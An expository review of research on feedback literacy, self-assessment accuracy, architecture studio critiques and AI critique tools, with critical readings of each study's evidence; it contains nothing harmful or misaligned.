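# Feedback literacy and AI tutors: how feedback can build learners' ability to judge their own work

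## Feedback literacy, evaluative judgement and self-assessment: the basic ideas

In education research, feedback literacy means the understandings, capacities and dispositions a learner needs to make sense of feedback and use it. Researchers in this field, most of whom study university students, evaluate feedback by whether learners come to judge their own work well enough to manage without the teacher, classmate or workplace supervisor who has been judging it for them. Feedback can also come from an AI tutor, which here means a program built on a large language model that explains, questions and comments in ordinary prose, at any hour and about as often as the learner likes. A student who can always ask a program whether an essay is any good has less reason to work it out alone, so it matters a good deal how well the student can judge their own work once the feedback stops.

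### Sadler's three conditions

Much of the later work goes back to *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989), which addresses a problem familiar to most teachers. Students often improve little or not at all, even when they regularly receive valid and reliable judgements of their work. Sadler suspected that something was missing from the teaching itself. To improve, a learner has to understand the standard they are aiming for, compare their current work with it, and act to close some of the gap. Sadler argued that the learner must meet all three conditions together, while the work is still in progress.

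This account explains why an accurate mark can achieve so little. A student who gets a 58 learns that a gap exists, but the mark will not help improve the essay unless the student can see what separates it from one worth 70 and knows how to rewrite it. Sadler adopted a definition in which information about a gap counts as feedback only when someone uses it to alter the gap, and called unused information "dangling data". Sadler also thought that a grade may do harm by drawing attention away from the criteria behind it.

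Sadler meant the theory for work that people judge on several criteria at once, and thought it less relevant where answers are simply right or wrong. Some of those criteria are fuzzy. Originality in an essay, for instance, is a matter of degree, and the word means little to a student who has not seen it applied to particular essays. Experienced judges also decide which criteria matter for a given piece, and often cannot list them all beforehand. A printed list of criteria therefore does little to give students a concept of quality. Sadler's remedy was to let students evaluate real work themselves. Sadler described the aim of many instructional systems as moving learners from feedback, where the information comes from outside, to self-monitoring, where they generate it.

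### Feedback literacy and evaluative judgement

Sutton (2012), in *Conceptualizing feedback literacy*, used a working definition of feedback literacy as the ability to read, interpret and use written feedback. Sutton treated this ability as one part of a broader academic literacy, with epistemological, ontological and practical dimensions (roughly, what students come to know, who they take themselves to be, and what they do). Carless and Boud (2018), in *The development of student feedback literacy*, widened the working definition to the one given at the start of this section. They also redefined feedback as a process in which learners make sense of information from teachers, peers, relatives or automated systems and use it to improve their work or their ways of learning.

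Carless and Boud divide feedback literacy into four parts:

- Appreciating feedback: knowing what it is for, and that the learner has an active role in it.
- Making judgements: assessing academic work, one's own and other people's, with growing soundness.
- Managing affect: keeping one's balance when comments are critical, and continuing to ask for them.
- Taking action: having strategies for acting on comments, and using them.

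They propose that appreciating feedback, making judgements and handling emotion together make learners more likely to act. This is plausible, but their paper is conceptual and does not test it.

The part about judgement has its own literature. In *Developing evaluative judgement*, Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018) define evaluative judgement as "the capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others", and argue that universities should make it a goal of their courses. They want to adapt practices such as peer assessment, rubrics (grids of criteria and levels of performance) and exemplars (samples of student work chosen to show differences in quality) to this purpose.

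*Creating an agenda for developing students' evaluative judgement* (Boud, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) describes an exercise of this type that Graham Gibbs established in the 1970s. First-year students read several essays written for an assignment like the one they are about to do. In small groups, they decide which is best and list exactly how it differs from the others. They then use the list on their own essays, without needing to be told the criteria. In another exercise, from the teaching of Boud and colleagues, students submit an assignment with a written account of how well it meets criteria agreed in class, and the teacher comments only on how well they have judged it.

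Judging well and producing well are different abilities. Boud and colleagues note that a learner could reach a high level of evaluative judgement and still be unable to create good work. Sadler had earlier made the same point by quoting the eighteenth-century poet William Shenstone: "Every good poet includes a critick; the reverse will not hold."

A learner who has a concept of quality and can compare work with it, as Sadler's first two conditions require, has evaluative judgement. To close the gap between the work and that concept, the learner also needs a range of ways to improve the work. Feedback literacy includes judgement, action, an understanding of what feedback is for, and some control over one's reaction to it. In self-assessment, learners apply their judgement to their own work or knowledge, with or without giving it a mark. Comparing their work with something else also produces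 internal feedback, which is what learners tell themselves as a result of the comparison.

A better essay does not necessarily show better judgement, because the student may have improved their technique or copied in a teacher's corrections. Boud and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to track students' progress in judgement other than by observing improved work, which they call "rather indirect".

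### Self-assessment as a mark and as a way of learning

"Self-assessment" covers activities as different as guessing an exam grade and checking a draft against a checklist to rewrite the weak parts. *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* (Andrade, 2019) sorts these activities by purpose. Summative self-assessment produces a final judgement, such as a self-assigned grade, while formative self-assessment produces information the learner can still use. Andrade considers self-assessment almost pointless if learners have no chance to correct anything.

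Andrade's own studies with elementary and middle school pupils illustrate the formative version. Pupils read a model paper, helped to draw up criteria and wrote a draft. They then underlined a phrase from the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", in blue pencil and used the same colour to mark where their draft stated one. Pupils who could not find an opinion in their draft wrote a reminder to add one in the final version. Their writing scored higher on every criterion they had assessed this way.

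In *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021) pooled 98 effects from 26 studies of formative self-assessment in higher education. On average, students who self-assessed did better by a little under half a standard deviation (g = 0.455, 95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.666), where g is the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. The effects varied widely, and 26.5% were negative.

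Yan and colleagues then compared features of the interventions and found only one that made a statistically significant difference, which was whether students also received feedback on their performance from someone else. The average effect was 0.664 with this feedback and 0.213 without it, and the confidence interval for the lower figure included zero. Training students in self-assessment made almost no difference (0.477 with training, 0.446 without). Interventions that let students revise their self-assessment had larger effects (0.594 against 0.304), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

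The evidence that self-assessment needs outside feedback to work is weaker than it looks. If a comparison group did not receive the extra feedback, some of the gain may have come from the feedback alone, and Yan and colleagues rated the research quality as strong for only two of the 98 effects. The evidence for the average benefit is stronger, because earlier reviews of school studies, which Yan and colleagues cite, found similar effects. Brown and Harris (2013) found a median effect between 0.40 and 0.45, and Youde (2019) found a mean of 0.46.

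Grading their own work may help students less than fuller forms of self-assessment. Yan and colleagues cite Sanchez and colleagues' (2017) meta-analysis of self-grading alone, which found an average effect of 0.34. Yan and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller because students can guess a grade without thinking about criteria. That may be right, but Sanchez and colleagues studied school pupils rather than university students, which could also explain the difference.

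All of these figures concern performance. They say nothing about whether the students became better judges of their work.

### Bias, absolute error and rank order

Self-assessment accuracy is how closely a learner's judgement of their own work matches an independent standard, usually a teacher's mark. The several ways to calculate it can give very different impressions of the same class. For example, five students might mark their own essays out of 100 before seeing the teacher's mark.

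| Student | Teacher's mark | Self-mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 64 | +12 |
| B | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| C | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| E | 78 | 72 | −6 |

Bias is the average of self-mark minus teacher's mark. The differences add up to 15, so the bias is 15 ÷ 5 = +3, a slight overestimate. Mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, which is (12 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 6) ÷ 5 = 5.4. It is larger than the bias because student E's underestimate no longer cancels part of the others' overestimates. Rank-order accuracy measures only how closely the students' order by self-mark matches their order by teacher's mark. Here the two orders are identical.

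This class could truthfully be described as nearly unbiased, as typically wrong by more than five marks, or, judged by correlation, as flawless at self-marking. The correlation between the two sets of marks is above 0.99, even though student A, who scored 52, expects 64. Zero bias would be even weaker evidence of accurate self-marking, since a class in which half the students guess ten marks too high and half guess ten too low has no bias. An early meta-analysis, *Student self-assessment in higher education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989), had already separated relative from absolute judgement of performance.

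Calibration is a related idea that describes how closely a student's confidence matches their accuracy. A student who feels 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets eight right is well calibrated.

The teacher's mark is also a judgement. For work with fuzzy criteria, Sadler saw no independent way to confirm an appraisal: "The final court of appeal is to another qualitative judgment." Part of what researchers record as students' error is therefore disagreement that two teachers might also have.

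### How accurate students are

*How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023), the largest recent synthesis, reviewed 160 articles with data from 29,352 participants. Students overestimated their work slightly (g = 0.206), which would be a bias of about two points in a course where marks have a standard deviation of ten points. The average relationship between students' marks and experts' marks was z = 0.472. If z is Fisher's transformation of a correlation, as is usual in meta-analysis, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so self-marks account for roughly a fifth of the variation in expert marks. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (Li and Zhang, 2020) found almost the same figure, 0.466, in 67 studies of language learners.

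The moderate correlation that León and colleagues found is more informative than the small bias, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel when averaged over thousands of people. The correlation means that a self-mark gives only a rough idea of where a particular student stands.

León and colleagues tested nine possible moderators (conditions that might change the result). Students overestimated their work less when they received feedback, had more experience of self-assessment and knew more about the subject. The last finding fits a suggestion by Panadero, Brown and Strijbos (2016), in *The future of student self-assessment*, that students may need expertise in a task before they can judge their work on it accurately. If so, the learners who most need to know where they are weak are the least able to tell.

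The other two moderators are harder to interpret. Primary and secondary pupils overestimated themselves less than older students did. Falchikov and Boud, looking only at higher education, had found that students in advanced courses were more accurate than those in introductory ones. These results need not conflict, since they concern different age ranges. But Browne, who summarised the review for the company MARIO Education, points out that most of the studies came from higher education, so the estimate for school pupils rests on less evidence.

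Overestimation was also smaller when the assessment did not have a formative purpose. Andrade had argued nearly the reverse, that students judge themselves fairly consistently with outside assessors when the exercise is meant to help them learn. Andrade's clearest evidence against summative self-marking is an experiment by Tejeiro and colleagues (2012) with 122 students in teacher education, half of whom knew that their self-assigned grade would count for 5% of the final one. Both groups marked themselves higher than their professors did, but in the group whose marks counted, the overestimates were much larger and bore no relationship to the professors' marks. Interviews confirmed that these students wanted to raise their final grades.

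These findings may be compatible. A non-formative assessment doesn't necessarily reward students for overrating their work, as when a researcher just asks them to predict a score. León and colleagues wonder whether anyone ever tells students in formative exercises that accuracy matters. But they also report that the studies differ greatly and lack crucial methodological information, so comparing them cannot show that the purpose of the assessment caused the difference in results.

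Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, found a group that instead underrated its own work. Their 112 psychology students at a public university in Madrid attended a seminar on academic writing, wrote an essay and, a few days later, scored it aloud from 0 to 10. They had no rubric and had not yet seen any feedback, which makes this a prior self-assessment. The score had no consequences for them. The students gave themselves 6.67 on average and the instructor gave them 7.01, a bias of about −0.35.

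The abstract's phrase "most students slightly underestimating" overstates the result. Pinedo and colleagues counted 40 students who underestimated, 24 who overestimated and 48 who were fairly accurate, within about a point of the instructor. (The paper gives the limit as 1 point in one place and 1.4 in another.) They also report the average difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic, t = −1.918 with 111 degrees of freedom, gives a two-sided p-value of nearly 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study is better evidence that not all students overestimate their work than that students of this kind underestimate it.

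More strikingly, the two sets of scores agreed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.246, well below the average in León and colleagues' review. The differences between them had a standard deviation of 1.90 points on a ten-point scale. On average, students with low essay scores overestimated their scores by 1.17 points, while those in the middle underestimated theirs by 0.77 and high scorers by 2.02. This pattern is associated with the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, though critics attribute at least part of it to the statistics of comparing two imperfectly related scores.

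Pinedo and colleagues also asked the students, once they had seen the instructor's score, to explain why their own score differed. Few blamed the criteria. Of the 40 underestimators, 31 blamed a pessimistic view of their own work, and several said they would rather be pleasantly surprised than disappointed. One first-year student, whose self-score was two points below the instructor's, still disagreed afterwards: "I do not see my text as good enough for a 9." A third of the overestimators mentioned overconfidence or high self-esteem. The students gave these explanations after the fact, and people do not always know why they judged as they did. But if the explanations are even partly right, clearer criteria would not be enough for many of these students, and a general warning against overconfidence would make the strongest writers' self-scores less accurate.

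## The studio critique in design and architecture schools

Architecture students spend much of their time designing buildings that will not be built. They work for weeks in a shared room, the studio, where teachers regularly stop to criticise the work on the drawing table. Throughout their training, students hear experienced designers judge unfinished work, including their own. Other design schools teach similarly.

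The critique, or crit, has three main forms. In a desk critique, a teacher goes through one student's current drawings with them. In a pin-up, several students hang work in progress on a wall for the teacher and the rest of the group to discuss. In a jury, held at the end of a project, each student presents drawings and models to a panel of critics, often including outsiders, in front of the class. *The Analytics of Power* (Webster, 2007) traces the jury to the nineteenth-century École des Beaux-Arts, where the studio master presented students' designs to a panel of judges. It became common for students to present and defend their own work only after the Second World War.

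### A desk critique: Quist and Petra

The best-known account of a desk critique is Donald Schön's chapter *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (1983), which reproduces a session of about twenty minutes between a tutor, Quist, and a student, Petra. Quist had asked twenty students to design an elementary school for a sloping site, and Petra had been working on her design for several weeks.

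Petra speaks first and lists her problems, the main one being that her building does not fit the slope. Her six classrooms seemed too small to do much with, so she has replaced them with three larger L-shaped units that put neighbouring grades together. She knows roughly where the scheme isn't working, but not how to fix it.

Quist reframes the problem Petra has described. He says the site is too "screwy" to give the building its shape, so she should impose a geometry of her own, even an arbitrary one, and break it open later if she needs to. Her L-shaped classrooms can supply that geometry.

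He then lays tracing paper over her sketches and draws while talking. He sets the three classrooms into the slope at different levels. The ground drops about fifteen feet across them, which allows steps of up to five feet, about the height of a child at the school, so the steps could form child-sized nooks. He tries the kindergarten and the administration in new places and remarks that the plan now "works slightly with the contours". He extends a gallery that Petra had thought of as a passageway, imagines looking down from it, and finds the result "nice".

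When they pause to look at the design so far, Petra says that it makes much more sense, and Quist points out that the gallery has become, in a minor way, the major thing about it. When they come back to the administration, he calls one position for it "horrible" because it "ruins the whole idea". Nobody could have made that objection at the start of the session, because the design did not yet have a whole idea.

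Quist ends by telling Petra to work on the dimensions and to draw and try out different grids. Petra says you can see that a shape is wrong, but it is very hard to get down to the reason. "That is what you are here for," Quist replies. He adds that, as a general principle, she should keep moving back and forth between the single unit and the whole.

In Schön's analysis, Quist judges each move by whether its consequences are desirable, whether it fits what earlier moves have committed him to, and what new problems or possibilities it creates. Petra hears him judge her own drawings this way while she can still change them.

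However, Petra does little of the judging herself. Quist leaves her a few decisions, such as whether a change of level needs a wall or steps, but he cuts her off when she starts to say what she has understood. Schön concedes that Quist is almost too good. Quist shows no sign of making or correcting a mistake, and he says so little about how he decides that a student could easily miss the method. Petra then works alone until her next review, but Schön describes no plan to reduce Quist's help as she improves. He also did not test whether she later became better at finding the reasons herself.

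### What students may learn from spoken critique

The desk critique gave Petra criteria that came out of the drawing, whereas a written comment that the building did not fit the slope would have told her what she already knew. Quist drew the five-foot steps without starting from a rule about them, then noticed what they could be used for, which gave him a reason to keep them. Sadler had argued that experienced judges cannot list all their criteria in advance, and in a desk critique a student can watch such a judge discover some of them.

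Pin-ups and juries add the chance to learn from other students' work. If twenty students have designed a school for the same hillside, each can hear an expert assess solutions they rejected or never considered. Students also have to defend their choices aloud. Someone who must explain why the entrance is on the north side has to find a reason, or will notice that there isn't one.

Very little of this has been tested. Schön built his account of designing on a single session, chosen as an example. *The work of critique in architectural education* (Lymer, 2010) also relied on close observation. Such studies can show how critics explain their judgements, but to find out whether students' own judgement improves, researchers would have to score it and compare students taught in different ways. Observation can still provide evidence against the hopes for the format. In the juries Webster watched,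 critics often invited the student audience to join the discussion, but the students rarely did.

### Criticism of the jury, and the reforms offered in reply

Webster spent a year studying juries at a British architecture school with about five hundred students. She observed nine juries, involving sixty students from the first, third and sixth years, and interviewed three students from each jury before and after it. The juries were meant to give feedback, and the school awarded marks through a separate portfolio examination. All the critics told Webster that they were there to support learning through dialogue.

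Of the 27 students interviewed, seven found the jury motivating and twelve found it demotivating. Critics treated students very differently depending on their ability. They talked to the best fifth or so of each group as colleagues and spent time developing their ideas. Many critics interrupted the weakest students and used words like "rubbish" and "incompetent", and one corrected a third-year student's drawings in red pen. Only three of the nine critics observed clearly helped very weak students with questions, practical remedies and encouragement.

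The students responded by managing the impression they made. Half of those interviewed had worked through the night before their jury. Many agreed with comments they did not understand, and told Webster afterwards that they had wanted to avoid being shown up or to get the jury over with. Even the most able students said they were trying to do well rather than to reflect honestly on what they had learned. Critics cannot correct a mistaken judgement if the student hides every doubt, and comments that students only pretend to understand become what Sadler called "dangling data", because the students cannot use them to improve their work.

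Webster studied only one school and started with a theory of power, from the philosopher Michel Foucault, that would lead a researcher to look for deference. But some findings, such as students feigning agreement, are hard to dismiss, and Webster also reports similar accounts from the United States and Australia. The study did not measure how well students judged their own work, so it cannot show that juries make them worse at it.

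Webster proposed that schools stop holding a jury after every project and use different events for different purposes. Tutors and students at the school suggested exhibitions, tutorials with visiting experts, peer reviews in small groups, and an exercise in which students would assess their own work against explicit criteria before submitting their portfolios. The jury did not require students to assess their own work first. The school planned to introduce several of the suggestions in 2006–07.

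Other reformers have kept the critique and changed its conditions. Parsons and Gray (2022), in *Separating Grading and Feedback in UX Design Studios*, describe user-experience design courses that separate grades from feedback so that students have more control and learn to reflect on their practice. *Redesigning the Design Crit* reports a New Zealand trial that compared alternative formats with the traditional crit in architecture, interior architecture and landscape architecture. The researchers judged the formats mainly by what students said in focus groups, and left objective measures of learning to future research.

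Some teachers think the reaction has gone too far. In the Future Cities Project's *Five Critical Essays on The Crit* (2023), Austin Williams of Kingston School of Art urges colleagues to see themselves as helpful rather than toxic and not to fear making fundamental judgements. His essay is advocacy, but Schön's transcript gives it some support. Quist is blunt when he says "horrible", but he also gives Petra a reason and a better position for the administration, and she can use both. In the juries Webster studied, the students who most needed that sort of explanation were the least likely to get it.

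### Reflecting before or after other people's comments

If students are to learn to judge their own work, it seems sensible to have them do so before they hear from anyone else. Yen, Dow and colleagues (2017), in *Listen to Others, Listen to Yourself*, tested a version of this idea online with 90 people, most of them novices. Each person spent about an hour designing a flyer for a half marathon. Two days later, they did one of five activities and then had half an hour to revise the flyer.

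Some participants read six comments from paid online reviewers, and others wrote a reflection on their concept, what they had done well, and what was weak. Two groups did both, in opposite orders, and a control group did neither. Three professional designers rated every flyer from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from or whether it was a first or revised version. Participants rated their own flyers on the same scale. The table also shows how far each group's average self-rating was above or below the experts' average, calculated from the published averages.

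| Activity before revising | People | Experts' rating, first → revised | Own rating, first → revised | Bias, first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | 20 | 3.60 → 3.75 | 4.30 → 5.30 | +0.70 → +1.55 |
| Feedback only | 14 | 3.26 → 3.43 | 4.71 → 5.07 | +1.45 → +1.64 |
| Reflection, then feedback | 18 | 3.76 → 3.76 | 4.11 → 5.00 | +0.35 → +1.24 |
| Feedback, then reflection | 18 | 3.15 → 3.69 | 4.67 → 5.06 | +1.52 → +1.37 |
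| Neither | 20 | 2.97 → 3.18 | 5.15 → 5.55 | +2.18 → +2.37 |

Yen and colleagues conclude that reflection works best after feedback, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. Experts' ratings of the flyers rose by a statistically significant amount only in the group that read feedback and then reflected, but a significant gain in one group and not in another does not show that the two gains differ. When Yen and colleagues compared all the groups together, they found no effect of the activity and no interaction between activity and revision. The group that reflected after feedback also started with lower-rated flyers than most of the others, so it had more room to improve. The control group, which did neither activity, gained slightly more in quality (0.21 points) than the groups that only reflected (0.15) or only read feedback (0.17), although the abstract describes either activity alone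 as better than neither.

Yen and colleagues also say that people who reflected after feedback did not overestimate their performance. That holds for how much they thought they had improved, but they still rated their revised flyers much higher than the experts did. In both groups that reflected without having seen feedback, bias rose by almost a point. This doesn't establish that reflecting first makes people overconfident, because the groups' biases already ranged from 0.35 to 2.18 before they had done anything different, and the two groups whose bias rose most were the two that had started lowest. Some of the change is probably drift back towards the average. Novices may also just use a seven-point scale more generously than professionals do.

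The clearest effect was on what people thought about. When they reflected after reading comments, 19% of their points concerned the flyer's overall theme, compared with 39% when they reflected before reading them and 48% when they had no comments. Points about colours, fonts and images made up much of the difference. Other people's comments seem to have drawn attention away from whether the idea was any good, which suggests a reason to reflect first, even though the experiment found no gain in quality from doing so.

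Related studies had loosely similar results. *How to give effective design feedback*, one researcher's summary of an experiment, reports that designers revised better when a critic asked an open-ended question and then gave an assessment than when they received only one of the two. In *Designing interactive scaffolds to encourage reflection on peer feedback*, Cook, Dow and Hammer (2020) tried three ways of helping students in university game design courses think about classmates' comments. The most effective gave students time to reflect alone before their team discussed the comments. It also included time limits and help with setting priorities, so reflecting alone may not be why it worked best.

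Timing also matters when feedback is available on demand. In *When to Give Feedback*, E, Yen and colleagues (2024) asked 20 novices to design an Instagram post for a dance workshop. Half could request feedback as often as they liked after making a rough layout, and half could request it only once, after a full draft. The participants thought the comments came from software, but trained human designers wrote them.

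People with constant access to feedback saw 6.8 comments on average and reduced the faults in their designs more than people who could request feedback only once, who saw 2.7. Those with a single request tended to check their own work before using it, while several people with constant access asked for feedback just before finishing and used that as their check. Four of the ten people with constant access described revising without thinking critically, and one had trusted the tool more than themselves.

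E and colleagues also tested whether participants could spot faults in someone else's poster, before and after the task. People with constant access became more confident that they could, but both groups did slightly worse the second time. The second test used a different poster, which may have been harder. Still, there was no sign that their judgement had improved, and a survey that measured only confidence would have made the result look like a success.

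### AI critique in design courses

In *VizCrit*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 36 undergraduates with little or no design experience a deliberately flawed poster to improve. A third of the students had only textbook explanations of design principles. Another third saw coloured annotations on their own poster that highlighted things such as spacing and alignment without suggesting changes. The rest saw annotations that marked specific faults and suggested fixes. VizCrit generates its feedback with hand-designed rules rather than a language model.

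Two of the researchers, both with design expertise, checked a random sample of the annotations that students had seen. They rated the attention-drawing annotations 92% accurate and the fault-marking ones 89%. This agreement is high, but they were checking existing comments on features that rules can measure fairly easily. The result does not show that they would have picked out the same faults unprompted, much less that software can judge whether a poster is original.

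The students mostly did what the fault-marking version suggested. They acted at once on 82% of the annotations they viewed and reflected aloud on 15%. With the version that only drew attention, they acted at once on 42% and reflected aloud on 34%. One student using the fault-marking version enlarged a title, was surprised that the alert remained, and enlarged it again until the alert went away. A student using the other version also enlarged a title, saw that the tool still rated its emphasis as only medium, and decided she was satisfied.

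The second student may have been wrong, even though she showed more independence. The finished posters averaged 0.75 faults with the version that marked faults and fixes, 1.54 with attention-drawing annotations, and 1.92 with the textbook. Only the difference between the first and last was statistically significant. Scores on a test of design principles also improved slightly more with the fault-marking version, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With twelve students per group, the study could have missed a real effect on learning in either direction.

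Li and colleagues think the fault-marking version inflated students' sense of their own creativity. Those students scored 83 on a creativity questionnaire, against 65 for the textbook group, but the researchers' creativity ratings of the posters did not differ significantly between groups. The textbook group's posters had the highest average rating, 7.04 out of 10 against about 5 for both other groups. However, the questionnaire, the Creativity Support Index, covers things like enjoyment and whether the results were worth the effort, so students could score highly because they enjoyed the tool, without overrating what they made with it. When students rated their final designs directly, the groups did not differ significantly.

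Much of the evidence on language models is about what students think of them. Salazar Rodriguez, Joyce and colleagues (2026), in *Student Perceptions of Large Language Models Use in Self-Reflection and Design Critique*, surveyed 22 architecture students in Singapore who already used these models in their studio work, and interviewed some of them. Most (85%) rated the models' feedback as clearer than human tutors' feedback, but only 45% rated it as more useful. Over a third complained that the model misunderstood what they intended their design to do, and about as many found its answers too generic. The students used the models mainly while revising designs and after critiques, when the models could help them make sense of the jury's comments.

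The obstacle to reflection that these students named most often was not knowing what to evaluate (30%); few named emotional discomfort (5%). A model can list things to look at, and nearly all the students said it helped them organise their thoughts. The study did not compare the students' judgements or the model's with a tutor's, so it does not show whether the students then judged their designs more accurately. The complaints concern models in use by early 2026, and newer ones may be better at recognising what a design is for.

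Lack of context was also a problem in *FeedQUAC* (2025), in which eight designers heard a running spoken commentary from an AI as they worked on 3D models. Students can notice faults in what AI tools give them. In *Tracing the Invisible* (2025), one student design team complained that the colours and style of generated images were wrong, and another found the suggested names uninspired but useful as a starting point. Both teams were exercising evaluative judgement, but on the AI's work rather than their own.

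Several newer systems try to get students to think more. *Critsly* (Kadir, Salazar Rodriguez and Ali, 2026) presents a shared digital board on which the AI's critique takes account of the student's stated intentions and earlier feedback. The system also guides students through a reflection. But it generates an action plan too, and students need to practise deciding how to act on comments. A later paper, *Critsly and StudioCrit* (2026), reports a simulation-based study of whether the system is ready for use, which does not show how a class would use it.

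*Large Language Models in Architecture Studio* (2025) proposes mock juries in which students rehearse their arguments against AI-generated jurors. This might make some students less nervous, but if juries already reward performance, rehearsal could improve students' performance without improving their judgement. *Feed-O-Meter* (2025) seems closer to what studio teaching is supposed to achieve, because the student acts as the critic. In its user study, 24 design students practised giving feedback to an AI that played a design student.

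AI can also argue with the designer. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), novice interaction designers worked on a public service in two rounds, separated by an activity meant to make them reconsider. They reported in a questionnaire how confident they were in detecting problems in their design. Comparing their answers with an expert's count of the problems they had found and missed would show how well calibrated their confidence was.

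## University courses that teach students to use feedback

Many universities now directly teach students what feedback is for, how to read it and what to do with it, whereas Petra had to pick up Quist's way of judging by listening to him. They do this in workshops, online modules, or courses in which students repeatedly assess themselves and each other. If feedback literacy is a set of capacities, this teaching should be able to improve it.

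### What sixteen studies tested

*Can students' feedback literacy be improved?* (Little, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) searched seven databases and found only 16 studies of teaching students to use feedback, 11 of them published in 2021. Samples ranged from 4 to 383 students and averaged 109. Ten studies mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, five used only qualitative methods and one used only quantitative methods. Over half came from health-related subjects (including psychology). Only one study reused an existing programme, so there was almost no replication.

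Almost all the studies reported that students felt more positive about feedback, and many reported greater confidence. Students often came to see themselves as active participants in the process. One student wrote, "I understand that I have a bigger role in feedback than before."

Researchers seldom tested whether students judged work better or produced better work. When they did measure evaluative judgement, they often asked students how capable they felt of judging. Such self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test because confidence can rise without ability, as it did among E and colleagues' novice designers.

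Only two of the 16 studies tracked behaviour, both through peer marking. Tripodi, Vaughan and Wospil (2021) graded health students on the feedback they gave classmates, before and after a module on feedback literacy. Fernández-Toro and Duensing (2021) had language students mark two sample assignments and discuss them in an online forum, then used the marks to check whether the students' judgement had improved. Both studies examined how students judged other people's work, and students may find it harder to judge their own.

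Little and colleagues state that there is no direct evidence that the interventions changed students' behaviour, yet they write that their results "demonstrate that feedback literacy capacities can be successfully improved". That conclusion holds only if a capacity is mostly what students report about themselves. Many of the studies also did not compare students before and after the teaching. However, the review probably misses some relevant work, because its search terms left out studies that tried to improve the use of feedback but called it something else.

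*Mapping Student Feedback Literacy*, a later review presented at a conference in April 2026, compared 18 qualitative studies with twelve components of Carless and Boud's framework. It reports strong evidence that students recognise the value of feedback and manage their emotions about it, but relatively limited research on how they refine their judgement of their own work. Little and colleagues had found that hardly any interventions examined emotion. Both reviews could be right, because interviews can show that students cope with criticism without showing that a course taught them to.

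### A toolkit and a one-hour workshop

*The Developing Engagement with Feedback Toolkit (DEFT)*, which Naomi Winstone and Robert Nash first published in 2016, is a free set of teaching materials. It has four main parts: a glossary of terms that students had found confusing in teachers' comments, a short guide to using feedback, a set of workshop activities, and a portfolio where students collect comments from different assignments. Students helped design the toolkit and drafted the guide.

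In *Building Feedback Literacy*, Winstone, Mathlin and Nash (2019) evaluated the toolkit in three studies with psychology students. In the first, 92 undergraduates rated how often they put feedback into action, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated themselves at 61, thought they should be at 91, and expected to reach 80 with the toolkit. But they had read only a one-sentence description of each part, so the expected score of 80 shows little except that they liked the idea.

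In the second study, 13 students discussed the materials in small groups. They liked the guide's glossary and flowchart, but one said that students who want to act on feedback have probably already worked out how. Some thought the workshop should be compulsory, since few people would give up an hour for it otherwise.

The third study tested the workshop itself with first-year students. In one hour, they discussed what feedback is and why it can be hard to use, interpreted sample comments in groups, considered the emotions that feedback provokes, and decided what they could do about a second set of comments. They filled in a 14-item questionnaire just before the workshop and again a week later. Among the 77 students who completed it both times, the average score rose from 3.99 to 4.19 out of 5. This is a moderate effect (d = 0.62; d, like g, is in standard deviations) and very unlikely to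 be due to chance.

The meaning of the rise is less clear. Students rated their agreement with statements such as "In order to be useful, feedback needs to be acted upon." Someone who has spent an hour hearing this in class may well agree more strongly a week later without ever acting on a comment. Winstone and colleagues acknowledge that students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and note that the questionnaire had not been validated. The study also had no control group, and 26 of the 103 students did not complete the second questionnaire.

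The workshop also gave students little practice in evaluative judgement. In the activities that Winstone and colleagues describe, students interpreted someone else's comments and did not judge work themselves, although the full toolkit does include an activity on standards and criteria. This version of the workshop might help students understand a teacher's comments, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help them judge their own work without a teacher.

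### Rating oneself and one's teammates

Hoo, Deneen and Boud (2021), in *Developing student feedback literacy through self and peer assessment interventions*, describe a one-semester course in cross-cultural management at a Singapore university that gave students much more practice. Of its 107 students, 79 agreed to take part in the study. An early module explained the difference between productive and unproductive feedback, with examples. Students then worked in teams of five or six on three tasks: an expedition to a place in Singapore, a written assignment about an intercultural conflict, and a video based on that assignment.

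After each task, students rated themselves and their teammates from 1 to 5 on teamwork skills, such as communication and managing conflict, and added comments. They saw their teammates' anonymous feedback only after assessing themselves. Each student then wrote a journal entry comparing the two sets of ratings, recalling incidents that might explain them, and setting out a plan for the next task. In later entries, they had to say how well the plan had worked. The instructor also commented on the quality of the students' feedback.

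Hoo and colleagues coded all 237 journals for signs of seven capabilities from a framework by Molloy, Boud and Henderson (2020). The table shows the average number of passages per journal coded for each capability.

| Capability | Journal 1 | Journal 2 | Journal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to feedback as improvement | 4.06 | 5.28 | 6.91 |
| Appreciates feedback as an active process | 3.09 | 3.54 | 5.90 |
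| Elicits information to improve learning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Processes feedback information | 4.00 | 4.41 | 5.87 |
| Acknowledges and works with emotions | 1.85 | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Acknowledges feedback as a reciprocal process | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.82 |
| Acts on the outcomes of processing feedback | 3.51 | 4.76 | 5.19 |

All seven counts rose significantly between the first journal and the third, which Hoo and colleagues take as evidence that feedback literacy developed over the semester. However, the third journal included extra questions about what students had learned from evaluating themselves, evaluating their peers and receiving comments. Students who are asked about the benefits of giving and receiving feedback will naturally write more about them, and the counts for appreciating feedback and for seeing it as reciprocal rose most steeply in that journal. Between the first two journals,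 only three of the seven increases were statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group, and Hoo and colleagues do not report adjusting the counts for journal length.

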